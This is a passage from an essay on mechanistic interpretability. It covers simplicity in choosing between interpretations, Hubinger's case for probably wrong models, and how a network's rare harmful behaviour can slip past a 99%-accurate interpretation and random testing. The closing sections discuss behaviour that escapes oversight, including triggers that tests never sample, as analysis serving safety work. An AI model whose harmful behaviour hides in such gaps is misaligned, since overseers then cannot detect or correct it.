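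This is good evidence for the new interpretation, with two reservations. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof themselves, so a better one may exist, and the new interpretation fell short of the 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks. The result is also a problem for anyone who prefers the simplest statement, because the new interpretation takes longer to state than either of the old ones, and its extra detail made a short proof possible. A researcher who had settled the dispute by choosing the shorter of the two original accounts would have had no reason to look for the new one.

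According to the abstract of a later talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the seemingly conflicting original accounts all describe one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. (The exact theorem lets one recover a whole number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If these are 2 and 3, the number is 8.) If the accounts do describe the same algorithm, simplicity could at most have shown which one was more convenient.

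### Interpretations that are probably wrong

People can reason only with interpretations they can follow, so they may have to use one they expect to be false. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defends this in the forum post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*. He asks whether AI systems will run explicit searches internally or do something weirder and more complicated. He would always bet on something weirder, but that answer is likely to be right only because it covers so many possibilities, which also means it predicts almost nothing. A specific model that is literally false can still make accurate predictions if it partly resembles reality.

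A researcher can also learn from testing a model she doubts. Suppose she gives a specific mechanism a probability of 5% and "something else" 95%. She runs an experiment with ten possible results. If the mechanism is correct, one particular result is 90% likely, and if "something else" is correct, all ten are equally likely. The mechanism's probability rises to 32% if the predicted result appears and falls below 1% if it doesn't.

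Hubinger also recommends building several independent models and relying on the predictions they share. This helps only if the models don't share a mistake. For example, several interpretations fitted to brackets nested at most ten deep could all make the same wrong prediction about deeper ones.

Hubinger's post first said that networks are always "more messy" than people think. One reader called this exactly wrong. He had gone into biology expecting a mess and found it much less messy than that, and he thought the same was happening with neural networks, although their simple structure often isn't the one people had guessed. Hubinger changed "messy" to "weirder". Another reader had not found networks so simple when trying to interpret them, and thought opinions on this depend mostly on people's priors. A third accepted that Hubinger's argument holds for AI systems whose training objective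 already limits what they can do, but warned that plausible models in other subjects often make very wrong predictions.

The reader who had not found networks simple also proposed measuring the disagreement by asking how much of a network's performance a person could reproduce with a manual of a given length. In the reader's example, a network with 100 billion parameters has a prediction loss of 2, and a person using a 300-kilobyte manual, about the length of a short book, has a loss of 2.5. These losses are in natural-log units, so the network gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14%, and the person with the manual gives it about 8%. At 16 bits per parameter, the network is over 600,000 times larger than the manual. Most people would welcome such a manual, but they would also want to know what it left out.

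### The unexplained 1%

Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, and a short interpretation correctly predicts its output on 99% of them. On 100 of the other 10,000, the network does something harmful. Adding a rule that predicts those 100 cases would raise the interpretation's accuracy from 99% to 99.01%, an improvement that hardly anyone would notice.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. If a researcher tries 1,000 random requests, there is a 90% chance that none of them triggers the harmful behaviour. She needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger never appears in the kind of request she tests, she won't see the behaviour however many she tries.

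When she does see harmful cases, their effect depends on how she uses simplicity. Suppose the extra rule adds 40 bits to the short interpretation and raises the predicted probability of each harmful output from 0.001 to 0.9. Each case then favours the longer interpretation by log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. If she uses simplicity as a prior, five cases are enough to outweigh the 40 bits. But if her policy is to take the shortest interpretation with an error of at most 1%, she will keep the short one however many harmful cases she sees, because its error is still within the limit. In this respect, a working assumption that makes no claim about truth can be more dangerous than a belief.

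The weak form of explanatory optimism doesn't help, because it could be true even if nobody ever understood those 100 cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest one could measure "most" behaviour by variance explained, and behaviour this rare contributes almost nothing to the variance.

A user can guard against this by reporting the unexplained part as possible harm. If the interpretation predicts no harm on the requests it gets right, she can conclude only that the network does harm on at most 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day. Compact proofs rely on the same worst-case assumption about the unexplained part. Gross and colleagues note that their method works for any score, not just accuracy, so a proof could count one harmful output as heavily as thousands of ordinary mistakes.

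She can also set a stricter limit on error for the inputs that matter most. Gauderis and colleagues allow error to be measured only on chosen kinds of input, so an interpretation could be precise about requests involving weapons even if it is rough about small talk. This requires knowing in advance which kinds of input are dangerous.

If she doesn't know, the requests that the interpretation gets wrong are a good place to look. One in 100 of those leads to harm, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. Reviewing 500 random requests would give her about a 5% chance of finding a harmful case, while reviewing 500 of the failures would give her a 99% chance. A simple interpretation can therefore help her find the behaviour it fails to explain, but only if she keeps a list of the failures instead of reporting just its 99% accuracy.
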